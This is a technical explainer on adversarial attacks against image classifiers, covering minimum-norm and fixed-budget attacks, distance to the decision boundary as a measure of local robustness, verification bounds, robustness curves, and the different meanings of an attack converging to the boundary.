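# Adversarial Attacks That Converge to the Decision Boundary, and Distance to the Boundary as a Measure of Local Robustness

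## Classifiers, decision boundaries and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial attack makes a small change to an input, such as a photograph, so that a classifier puts it in a different class. The classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each class, and the surface between the regions is the decision boundary. An attack that searches for the smallest sufficient change tends to end on this boundary, because going further would make the change larger than necessary. The length of the change therefore estimates the input's distance from the boundary, which researchers use as a measure of how robust the classifier is at that input. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the attack's search method and the shape of the boundary.

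### Class scores and ties

An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a list of 784 pixel values. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is a list of 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values each). Researchers usually rescale the values to between 0 and 1. Each list is a vector x, a point in a space with one dimension per value.

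A classifier is a function that turns an input x into one score per class, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. These raw scores are usually called logits. Many networks also pass them through softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't change the predicted class.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. The logit margin of class c at an input x is f_c(x) minus the highest score among the other classes. It is positive inside the region of class c, zero on the boundary of that region and negative where another class scores higher. With only two classes, a single score is enough. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements*, use a network with one output F and a threshold t. Inputs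 with F(x) < t belong to one class, inputs with F(x) > t belong to the other, and the boundary is the level set F(x) = t.

Decision boundaries are easy to describe for affine classifiers. Each score is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant, so a tie between two given classes is one linear equation, and its solutions form a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes the region of a class in such a classifier as a convex polyhedron whose faces are pieces of these hyperplanes. Anyone who has a deep network can compute its scores at a chosen input, but there is no ready formula for the inputs where the top two scores are equal, so an attack has to search for them.

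### Gradients and norms

The gradient of a function at a point is the vector of its partial derivatives, and it points in the direction in which the function rises fastest. For an attack, the useful function is the score difference f_c − f_k, where c is the current class and k is a rival class. A step against the gradient of this function reduces the difference as quickly as possible. The gradient gives the slope at only one point, so it predicts the score difference elsewhere only as far as the function stays close to linear.

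What counts as "fastest" depends on how the length of a step is measured, and three norms are in common use. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates, the ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any single coordinate. For example, the change (0.3, −0.4) has ℓ1 length 0.7, ℓ2 length 0.5 and ℓ∞ length 0.4. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), attacks on images under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ change all the pixels slightly and look like a faint blur, while attacks under ℓ1 change a few pixels a lot and look like salt-and-pepper noise.

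The best direction depends on the norm. Suppose the score difference is affine with gradient w. Hölder's inequality, which Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, use for this purpose, says that a step of length ε can change the difference by at most ε times the dual norm of w. The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are each other's duals. Take w = (3, 4) and ε = 0.1:

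- Under ℓ2 the most a step can achieve is 0.5, by moving along w.
- Under ℓ∞ it is 0.7, by moving both coordinates the full 0.1.
- Under ℓ1 it is 0.4, by spending everything on the second coordinate.

Dimension matters a great deal because small changes to many input values can add up. If an image has 3,072 values and each has a weight of only 0.01 or −0.01, an ℓ∞ step of 8/255, about 3% of the pixel range, can still shift the score difference by 0.96.

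### ReLU networks

A neural network computes its scores in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds constants, and applies a non-linear function to each result. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer omits this function, so the logits can be negative.

For any input, some hidden units are active and the rest output zero. While that pattern holds, each unit computes a fixed linear function of the input (*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, 2019), and the whole network reduces to one affine map. Croce and colleagues write this map explicitly by multiplying the weight matrices together with the inactive units set to zero, which takes little more work than evaluating the network once. The inputs that share a pattern form a polytope, a region with flat sides,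 defined by one linear inequality per hidden unit that keeps the unit's sum on the same side of zero. There are finitely many patterns, so the scores are affine on each of finitely many regions, and they are continuous where the regions meet. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018) notes that the same holds for convolutional and residual networks with the usual pooling layers.

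A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes illustrates the effect on the boundary. Its two outputs are f₁ = 1 and f₂ = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂).

| Signs of x₁ and x₂ | f₁ − f₂ | Gradient of f₁ − f₂ | Decision boundary in this region |
|---|---|---|---|
| both positive | 1 − x₁ − x₂ | (−1, −1) | the segment x₁ + x₂ = 1 |
| x₁ positive, x₂ negative | 1 − x₁ | (−1, 0) | the half-line x₁ = 1 |
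| x₁ negative, x₂ positive | 1 − x₂ | (0, −1) | the half-line x₂ = 1 |
| both negative | 1 | (0, 0) | none |

The boundary is a continuous line with corners at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The gradient is constant within each region and jumps at the borders between regions. It is zero where both coordinates are negative, so it gives an attack that starts there no direction to follow, even though class 2 is a finite distance away.

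Larger networks behave in the same way but have far more regions. *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2019) points out that ReLU units, max-pooling and the choice of the best rival class cause, at worst, jumps in the gradient. The borders between regions have fewer dimensions than the input space, so an input almost never lies exactly on one, and the gradient almost always exists. A linear prediction from the gradient is exact up to the edge of the input's region but may be wrong beyond it. Croce and colleagues found that the regions are small in ordinarily trained networks, so a path from an input to the decision boundary is likely to cross several.

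### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ such that the classifier gives x + δ a different class from x. The altered input x + δ is an adversarial example. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use "adversarial perturbation" only for the smallest such change, but most writers use it for any change that alters the class, usually one small enough that a person would still see the original object. The norm of δ serves as a proxy for how visible the change is. The altered input must also be valid, which for an image means that every pixel stays between 0 and 1. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any new class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular one.

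The idea of adversarial perturbations is older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past a linear filter and leave the message readable. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon afterwards. Non-linear classifiers then looked like a possible remedy. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy got only 0.025% of the malicious files they tested past a non-linear detector of PDF malware.

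That strategy suited linear classifiers, however. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues easily evaded non-linear support vector machines and neural networks by following the gradient of the classifier's score.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same phenomenon while studying what deep image networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter the class the network assigned to it. Biggio and Roli recount that the group expected visible changes to the object or its background, but the changes were almost imperceptible. The group named the altered images "adversarial examples". NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits the two groups with independent discoveries.

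Both methods need white-box access, which means the attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture and parameters, and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the predicted labels or scores. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, observe that most attacks are white-box, and so are most attacks that search for the decision boundary. One exception is the Boundary Attack, which takes a random walk along the boundary using only labels. A criminal may well lack white-box access, but a researcher measuring the robustness of a model on the laboratory's own machines usually has it.

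### Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks

The 2013 papers posed different optimisation problems. Biggio and colleagues set a maximum distance from the original input and minimised the score for the malicious class within that limit. Szegedy and colleagues minimised the ℓ2 length of the perturbation while requiring that it change the class. Most later attacks use one of these two formulations.

A fixed-budget attack solves

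maximise L(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the true class, and ε is the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard form. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) attempts it in one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns to the permitted ball whenever a step leaves it.

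A minimum-norm attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f_k(x + δ) ≥ f_c(x + δ) for some rival class k.

Some definitions require a strict inequality, so a tie is not enough. This normally leaves the minimum perturbation length unchanged, and practical attacks step slightly across the boundary.

Only the minimum-norm problem has its solutions on the boundary. If the new class wins by a clear margin, it will still win after the point moves slightly back towards x, because the scores change continuously. A shorter perturbation would therefore have worked. The logit margin at a solution must be zero, which is why Zhang and colleagues speak of "zero-confidence" attacks.

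A fixed-budget attack can continue past the decision boundary because the loss keeps growing there and the objective does not reward staying close to x. In the small network above, the input (0.5, 0.2) belongs to class 1 with a margin of 0.3. The shortest ℓ2 perturbation that reaches a tie is (0.15, 0.15), of length 0.21. A fixed-budget attack with ε = 0.5 ends at about (0.85, 0.55), where class 2 leads by 0.41 and the boundary is 0.29 behind. With ε = 0.1, the attack stops short of the boundary and fails. The perturbation has length ε in both cases. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) notes that such attacks typically end on the surface of the permitted ball. The length therefore gives no information about the boundary. A successful attack shows that the boundary lies within ε of x, but a failed one does not rule this out, because the attack may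 have missed a way across.

Fixed-budget attacks have opposite-sounding names in the literature, which can mislead readers. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) calls them "maximum-confidence", meaning confidence in the wrong class, while *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* calls them "minimum-confidence", meaning confidence in the right class.

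If the loss is the negative of the logit margin and the attack finds the true maximum, maximizing the loss within a ball of radius ε is closely linked to finding the shortest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary. Some input in the ball reaches the boundary exactly when that perturbation is no longer than ε. The link is weaker for cross-entropy, the loss most networks train on, because a higher loss does not always mean a change of class. Cross-entropy depends only on the softmax value of the true class, and with ten classes, a value of 0.3 may be the highest or may be lower than another class's 0.4.

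Researchers disagree about which kind of attack makes the better test. Biggio and colleagues argue that an input that barely crosses the boundary makes a weak attack, because the defender can stop it by moving the decision threshold slightly. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend confident misclassification for security testing and minimal perturbations for studying a classifier's sensitivity. Pintor and colleagues prefer minimum-norm attacks, because one run per input gives the classifier's accuracy under attack at every perturbation budget, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, treat the choice as a trade-off between the size of the perturbation and the confidence of the error. Much of the disagreement reflects different purposes. A spammer benefits from crossing the boundary by some margin, but that margin adds error when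 the goal is to locate the boundary.

Minimum-norm problems are also harder to solve. Zhang and colleagues explain the difference in terms of convexity. In a fixed-budget attack, the constraint is a ball, which is convex, and for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms it is trivial to project an outside point back onto it. The only difficulty is optimizing the loss. A minimum-norm attack has a simple objective, the length of δ, but its constraint depends on the network's decision, so the edge of the permitted set is the decision boundary that the attack has to find.

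## Distance to the boundary as a measure of local robustness

Write F(x) for the class that a classifier predicts at x. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, define the robustness of F at x as

ρ(x) = inf { ‖δ‖ : F(x + δ) ≠ F(x) }.

Local robustness at an input can be measured by the infimum, or greatest lower bound, of the lengths of all perturbations that change the predicted class. The definition uses an infimum rather than a minimum because there may be no shortest such perturbation. Suppose a classifier on the number line predicts class A for numbers up to and including 1 and class B for larger numbers. Starting from 0, a step of exactly 1 to the right leaves the class unchanged, but any longer step to the right changes it. The infimum is therefore 1, which is also the distance from 0 to the decision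 boundary.

The infimum generally equals the distance to the boundary because the scores are continuous, so a straight path from x to an input of another class passes through a point where the top scores tie. The only exception is the degenerate case where another class's score equals the predicted class's score at some point but never exceeds it.

The boundary distance is a local measure because it describes a single input x. It is the radius of the largest ball around x whose interior contains only one class. The same classifier can have a large distance at one photograph and a tiny one at another. Moving an input by 0.1 changes its distance by at most 0.1, so a known distance gives some information about nearby inputs but none about inputs far away.

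Averaging the distances over the data gives a single figure for a model. Etmann and colleagues take the plain average, which *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) calls "class stability". That paper proves that, under certain conditions on the data, a classifier that fits noisy training labels and has high class stability needs on the order of n × d parameters, for n training examples with d values each. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide each distance by the length of the input before averaging, so a figure of 0.02 means a change of about 2% of the input's length.

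A mean distance can hide fragile inputs. Distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.7 have the same mean as four distances of 1, but the medians are 0.1 and 1. Etmann and colleagues report medians in their experiments because one of their attacks produced outliers. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) instead uses the minimum distance over a dataset, which depends only on the most fragile input.

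### The formula for affine classifiers

A binary classifier with an affine score f(x) = w·x + b predicts one class where f is positive and the other where f is negative. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, so x + δ lies on the decision boundary when w·δ = −f(x).

The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*, is the largest value that w·δ can take when δ has length 1. To cancel the score, the length of δ must therefore be at least |f(x)| / ‖w‖\*. Some direction attains the maximum, and a step of exactly that length along it, with the appropriate sign, reaches the boundary. Hence

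ρ(x) = |f(x)| / ‖w‖\*.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) gives the divisor for the three common norms: the largest absolute weight for ℓ1, the Euclidean length of w for ℓ2, and the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞.

For example, let f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 15 and take the input (3, 4). The score is 9 + 16 − 15 = 10.

| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of w = (3, 4) | Boundary distance | Shortest perturbation | Boundary point reached |
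|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | (−1.2, −1.6) | (1.8, 2.4) |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 | (−10/7, −10/7) | (11/7, 18/7) |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 2.5 | (0, −2.5) | (3, 1.5) |

All three boundary points satisfy 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 15. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) gives the shortest perturbation for every ℓp norm. For p between 1 and infinity, each coordinate moves in proportion to |wᵢ| raised to the power 1/(p − 1). At p = 2, the power is 1 and the perturbation is parallel to w. As p grows, the power approaches 0 and the coordinates with non-zero weights move by increasingly equal amounts. As p falls towards 1, the power grows without limit and the movement concentrates in the coordinate with the largest |wᵢ|.

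The choice of norm can change which of two classifiers is more robust. Suppose a second classifier also has a score of 10 at (3, 4) but has weights (5, 0). Its distance is 2 in all three norms. The two classifiers are equally robust in ℓ2, but the second is more robust in ℓ∞ and the first in ℓ1.

For a single affine classifier, the distances in different norms are fixed multiples of each other, so every norm ranks the inputs in the same order. This fails for curved boundaries. Göpfert and colleagues give the example of the parabola x₂ = x₁², where points that all lie at ℓ2 distance 1 from the curve have different ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances to it.

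For any decision boundary in a space of d input values, the ℓ∞ distance is at most the ℓ2 distance, and the ℓ2 distance is at most √d times the ℓ∞ distance. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55. A model that withstands ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 therefore also withstands ℓ2 perturbations of 8/255, but the ℓ2 guarantee is weak because a perturbation of that length, spread evenly over all the input values, changes each by less than 0.0006.

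### Several classes and piecewise affine scores

With more than two classes, the input leaves its region as soon as any rival catches up. For affine scores, the distance is the smallest of the pairwise distances:

ρ(x) = min over k ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_k(x)) / ‖w_c − w_k‖\*,

where c is the predicted class. Geometrically, this is the distance from x to the nearest face of the polyhedron that forms the region of class c.

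The class with the second-highest score is not always the one with the nearest boundary. If its score is 2 below the top score and the weight difference has dual norm 1, its boundary is 2 away. If the third-highest score is 5 below the top score but the weight difference for that class has dual norm 10, its boundary is only 0.5 away.

A ReLU network is affine around almost every input, so the same formula applies with gradients in place of weights. Etmann and colleagues prove that the result is exact if the affine region extends at least as far as the boundary in every direction. They add that networks typically violate this condition in practice. The two-unit network from the previous section, with f₁ = 1 and f₂ = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), shows what can happen in ℓ2:

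| Input | Predicted class | Distance from the formula | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.4) | 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| (0.2, −0.05) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| (1.5, 0.1) | 2 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | 1 | none, because the gradient is zero | 0.85 |

The formula can overestimate or underestimate the distance, so it isn't a bound, but it can still be useful on average. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Etmann and colleagues found that its median estimate was fairly close to the median distances measured using attacks, although they had trained the models they tested with a penalty on large gradients.

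Computing the exact distance to the boundary for a deep network requires a search over its affine regions. Even checking whether the boundary lies within a given radius of an input is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

### Quantities that resemble the boundary distance

The logit margin is the easiest measure to confuse with the distance, because both are zero on the boundary and positive away from it, but the margin depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying the example score by 10 gives f(x) = 30x₁ + 40x₂ − 150, which raises the score at (3, 4) from 10 to 100. The boundary is still the same line, and the ℓ2 distance is still 2 because the weights have grown by the same factor. Von Berg and colleagues point out that, for neural networks in general, rescaling the scores leaves every prediction unchanged, so the steepness of the score function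 need not reflect the geometry of the boundary.

If the margin cannot fall by more than L per unit of distance, the boundary is at least margin/L away. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call a model "margin-consistent" if its logit margins rank inputs in the same order as their distances to the boundary. Many robustly trained models come close to this.

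Confidence, meaning the highest softmax value, has the same weakness. With two classes and a logit margin of 10, the confidence is about 99.995%. Dividing both logits by 10 lowers it to 73%, again without moving the boundary. An input can therefore lie close to the boundary even when the model classifies it with very high confidence.

Robust accuracy at one budget is computed over a set of inputs and reflects only whether each input's distance to the boundary exceeds the budget. *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) compares a model that withstands perturbations up to just below the budget on every input with a model that withstands almost none. Both have a robust accuracy of 0%, but the first has a much larger average distance.

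The choice of budget can also decide which model looks better. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite sets of budgets with no member in common, there are a data distribution and two classifiers such that the first classifier has lower robust error at every budget in one set and the second has lower robust error at every budget in the other. They found similar reversals among real models. Yet 12 of the 22 adversarial robustness papers they checked, from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, reported results for only one budget.

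The distance from an input to the nearest input of another true class is a property of the data and does not depend on the classifier. Risse and colleagues call it the inter-class distance. The smallest values they found in ℓ∞, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, were 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs.

If a classifier labels two such inputs correctly, the boundary must pass between them, so neither input can be farther from the boundary than the inter-class distance. At least one must lie within half that distance of the boundary, because otherwise the midpoint would belong to both classes. Risse and colleagues say that accuracy and robustness must conflict once the perturbation budget reaches the full inter-class distance, but by the midpoint argument the conflict begins at half that distance. Half the inter-class distance is 0.135 for CIFAR-10, far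 above the common budget of 8/255 (0.031), and 0.035 for the traffic signs, only just above that budget.

### The robustness curve

Boundary distances determine robust accuracy at every budget. An input counts towards robust accuracy at budget ε if the classifier labels it correctly and no perturbation of length up to ε changes the class. Apart from borderline cases where the distance is exactly ε, this means that

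robust accuracy at ε = share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose boundary distance exceeds ε.

Plotting this share against ε gives the robustness curve. Göpfert and colleagues, who proposed the curve, and Risse and colleagues instead plot the robust error, which is one minus this share, so their curves rise with ε instead of falling.

Suppose a test set has five inputs. The classifier gets four right, with distances 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and one wrong. The curve of robust accuracy against budget starts at 80%, the ordinary accuracy, and drops to 60% at 0.5, 40% at 1, 20% at 1.5 and zero at 2. The area under the curve is 1, which is also the mean distance if the misclassified input counts as zero. The area equals the mean distance for any test set, so the mean distance summarises robust accuracy across all budgets rather than at a single one.

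In practice, researchers use attacks to estimate the distance to the boundary. An estimate is never less than the true distance, so a curve of estimated distances lies on or above the true curve and can make a model look more robust than it is.

Ngnawé and colleagues checked their distance measurements against robust accuracy. They ran FAB, a minimum-norm attack, on every test input for a range of models. They compared the share of correctly classified inputs with a measured ℓ∞ distance above 8/255 with the robust accuracy that AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks, gave at that budget. The two figures differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points for the CIFAR-10 models and 0.48 for the models trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The agreement is reassuring, but the attacks behind both figures could have missed the same weaknesses.

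### Misclassified inputs, pixel limits and unreachable classes

The definition of ρ(x) uses the predicted class, not the true one. Etmann and colleagues point out that this lets us estimate the distance on unlabelled data. The drawback is that a misclassified input far from the boundary counts as very robust. Two alternatives are common. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* defines the distance using the true label, so a misclassified input has distance zero. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, exclude misclassified inputs.

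The choice of convention can change the results considerably. If the misclassified input in the five-input example is at distance 3 from the boundary, the mean distance is 1.6 under the first convention, 1 under the second and 1.25 under the third. Göpfert and colleagues distinguish a robustness curve, which counts a misclassified input as an error at every budget, from a "margin curve", which records only whether the prediction changes and so starts at zero error for every classifier.

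Limits on pixel values can increase the distance to the boundary because they rule out some perturbations. For example, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1.6 has a score of 1.5 at the input (0.9, 0.1), so the affine formula gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.3. But if both values must stay between 0 and 1, the corresponding perturbation, (−0.18, −0.24), is invalid because it would take the second value below zero. The shortest valid perturbation that reaches the boundary lowers the second value by 0.1, to zero, and the first by about 0.37, for a length of about 0.38.

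Clipping the invalid result back into the permitted range gives (0.72, 0), where the score is still 0.56 and the class has not changed. Images with many black or white pixels, such as MNIST digits, are especially prone to this problem because those pixels can move in only one direction. A distance measured with pixel limits is therefore not directly comparable with one measured without them.

A straight path may also reach the pixel limits before it meets another class. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) started from 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the boundary along random directions within subspaces built from adversarial perturbations. They found a boundary point inside the pixel limits for at least 40% of directions in an ordinarily trained network and at least 60% in an adversarially trained one, whose training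 included attacked images. Many of the other directions gave no distance to the boundary.

If no perturbation changes the class, the distance is usually set to infinity. When perturbations can reach any valid input, this happens only if the classifier assigns every input the same class. Such a classifier is perfectly robust but useless, with an accuracy of 10% at every perturbation budget if there are ten equally common classes.

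For any other classifier the distance is finite. For images, the ℓ∞ distance is at most 0.5 if the predicted class differs from that of a uniform grey image, because changing each pixel by at most 0.5 turns any image into that grey one. A targeted distance, which counts only changes that lead to one particular predicted class, can still be infinite if the classifier never predicts that class.

A missing distance usually means that the attack failed or that the search stopped at a maximum radius. Leaving out inputs with missing distances biases the mean downwards if they are the most robust ones. The robustness curve avoids this problem up to the maximum radius if the search was complete, because computing it requires knowing only that these inputs' distances exceed each budget.

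### Critical ε

Neural network verification, which tries to prove properties of networks mathematically, also deals with the distance to the boundary. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) states the usual problem as proving, for a given input x and radius ε, that every input within ε of x has the same predicted class as x. Such a proof shows that the boundary is at least ε from x. A program that attempts these proofs is called a verifier.

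If a classifier assigns the same class to every input within one radius of a given input, it also does so within every smaller radius, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger. A single threshold therefore separates the radii at which this holds from those at which it fails. Bosman and colleagues call this threshold the critical ε. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) calls it the "local robustness bound" and defines it as the largest radius within which the class is constant, so any larger ball contains an input of another class.

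The critical ε equals the boundary distance, since every smaller radius is safe and every larger one contains a class-changing perturbation. Ngnawé and colleagues express this by writing the distance both as an infimum over class-changing perturbations and as a supremum over safe radii.

Bosman and colleagues estimate an input's distance to the boundary, the critical ε, by running a verifier at different radii. For 12 MNIST networks, they chose the radii by a form of binary search over a grid of 200 ℓ∞ values from 0.001 to 0.399, in steps of 0.002. If the verifier proves that 0.003 is safe and finds an adversarial example at 0.005, the critical ε lies between the two, and they record 0.003. This is a certified lower bound because the verifier has proved that no perturbation within that radius changes the class.

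For 61 of the 2,301 network-image pairs in that experiment, some queries ran out of time or memory, which left a wider gap between the largest radius proved safe and the smallest radius at which the verifier found an adversarial example. This happened more often with more complex networks.

An attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, so the true distance must lie between the certified lower bound and the distance the attack measures. Siedel and colleagues note that a plot of guaranteed accuracy against perturbation size can be read as the distribution of lower bounds on these distances. The true robustness curve lies between that plot and the curve of measured distances.

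## Three meanings of convergence to the boundary

A minimum-norm attack tries a sequence of inputs, called iterates, and returns the last or the best one. The statement that these iterates "converge to the boundary" has three possible meanings, and only one implies that the measured distance equals the boundary distance.

### Why a smallest perturbation ends on the boundary

Suppose a classifier predicts class c at x, and let δ be a shortest perturbation that changes the class. Let m(t) be the logit margin of class c at x + tδ, so m(0) > 0. If x + δ lay beyond the boundary, m(1) would be negative. Because the scores are continuous, m would then equal zero at some t strictly between 0 and 1, and the shorter perturbation tδ would already reach the boundary. This contradicts the choice of δ, so m(1) = 0 and x + δ lies on the boundary. *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural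 Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) gives this argument for two classes.

The proof treats a tie as a change of class. Brau and colleagues do this by giving tied inputs the label 0, which marks the prediction as untrustworthy. If a tie counts as the original class instead, there is no shortest class-changing perturbation, but class-changing perturbations whose lengths approach the infimum still end closer and closer to the boundary.

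With many classes, a point where c ties with a rival k lies on the decision boundary only if no third class scores higher. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, prove that a search for the nearest boundary point can ignore this condition. If a third class scored higher at the closest tie between c and any rival, it would have overtaken c earlier on the segment from x, and that earlier tie would be closer. An attack can therefore search for each rival's nearest tie with c separately and keep the closest one. The condition still matters for other ties, which may lie inside the region of a third class.

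All of this concerns the solution of the minimum-norm problem, not the output of an algorithm. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that different attacks, or the same attack with different settings, may return different perturbations for the same input.

### The perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary

The nearest boundary point has a second property, which restricts where on the boundary it can be. Let z = x + δ be a nearest boundary point in the ℓ2 norm, and let g = f_c − f_k be the score difference between the predicted class and the rival that ties with it at z. Suppose g is smooth near z and ∇g(z) ≠ 0. Then the boundary near z is a smooth surface, and ∇g(z) is perpendicular to it at z.

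Now move along the boundary on a path z(s) that passes through z at s = 0 with velocity v. The squared distance ‖z(s) − x‖² is smallest at s = 0, so its derivative there, 2(z − x)·v, must be zero. The same holds for every direction v along the surface. The perturbation is therefore perpendicular to the boundary at its end point, which gives two conditions:

g(z) = 0 and z − x = −λ∇g(z) for some λ > 0.

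The minus sign appears because g falls to zero at the end of the segment from x to z. For an input with n values, these are n + 1 equations in n + 1 unknowns, the coordinates of z and λ. A boundary point that satisfies them is a stationary boundary point, whether or not it is the nearest one to x.

The perpendicularity condition applies only to ℓ2. For the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 15 in the previous section, the shortest ℓ∞ perturbation from (3, 4) changes both coordinates equally, so it is not perpendicular to the line. In general, the shortest perturbation must lower the linear approximation of g at z at least as much as any other perturbation of the same length. Pixel limits can also prevent the shortest perturbation from being perpendicular to the boundary.

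The boundary of a ReLU network has corners, where g has no gradient. Alexandr and colleagues note that the nearest point may lie on a flat piece of the boundary or where pieces meet. At a corner, the perturbation must point opposite to some weighted average of the gradients on the adjoining pieces. In the two-unit network with f₁ = 1 and f₂ = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), the input (2, 0.5) belongs to class 2, and its nearest boundary point is the corner (1, 0). The gradients of f₂ − f₁ on either side of the corner are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their average is (1, 0.5). The perturbation is the opposite of this average, (−1, −0.5), which has length 1.12 and is not perpendicular to either piece.

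### Boundary, stationary and nearest-point convergence

The three claims that an author might make about an attack, from weakest to strongest, are:

- Boundary convergence: the iterates approach the boundary somewhere.
- Stationary convergence: the iterates approach a stationary boundary point.
- Nearest-point convergence: the iterates approach a nearest boundary point.

Each claim implies the ones above it. Boundary convergence is easy to obtain once an attack has found any input of another class. The attack can repeatedly halve the segment between that input and x, each time keeping the half whose ends have different classes. Ten halvings locate a crossing to within a thousandth of the segment's length. The distance from x to the crossing is an upper bound on the boundary distance, but it may be very loose because the direction was arbitrary.

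An example with an ellipse shows how much the claims can differ. Let x and y now be the two values of an input, and let the score difference be g = 1 − x²/4 − y². The predicted class is c inside the ellipse x²/4 + y² = 1 and another class outside it. The input is the centre, (0, 0).

Every boundary point has the form (2 cos θ, sin θ), and its squared distance from the centre is 4 cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 + 3 cos²θ. The derivative, −6 cos θ sin θ, is zero only where the ellipse crosses an axis, so the stationary boundary points are (±2, 0) and (0, ±1).

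| End point of the attack | Distance from the centre | Cosine of the angle between perturbation and normal | Strongest claim that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.89, 0.89) | 1.26 | 0.86 | boundary convergence |
| (±2, 0) | 2 | 1 | stationary convergence |
| (0, ±1) | 1 | 1 | nearest-point convergence |

The boundary distance is 1. An attack that ends at (2, 0) passes the perpendicularity test but overestimates this distance by a factor of two. An attack that ends at (0.89, 0.89) has a smaller error, even though it fails the test. The claims describe what a theorem guarantees, and a stronger guarantee does not always give a better estimate.

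The points (±2, 0) satisfy the first-order condition even though the distance is largest there, because the condition holds at maxima as well as minima. Curvature distinguishes the two. Paiton and colleagues state that where the boundary bends around the input, the radius of curvature at a nearest point must be larger than the point's distance from the input. (Equality is also possible, as a borderline case.) The radius is 1/2 at (±2, 0), less than the distance of 2, and 4 at (0, ±1), more than the distance of 1.

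A boundary point can pass both tests without being the nearest one. If the input moves up to (0, 0.5), the nearest boundary point is (0, 1), at distance 0.5. But the line from the input to (0, −1) is also perpendicular to the boundary, and the radius of curvature there, 4, exceeds the distance of 1.5. So (0, −1) is a local minimum of the distance, even though it is three times as far away as the nearest point. Nothing in the scores or gradients near (0, −1) can be used to detect the closer point on the other side.

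The three claims therefore differ in how easily a researcher can check them. The margin at the end point shows whether the point lies on the boundary, and one more gradient computation shows whether the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary there. To confirm that the end point is the nearest boundary point, the researcher has to rule out any closer one.

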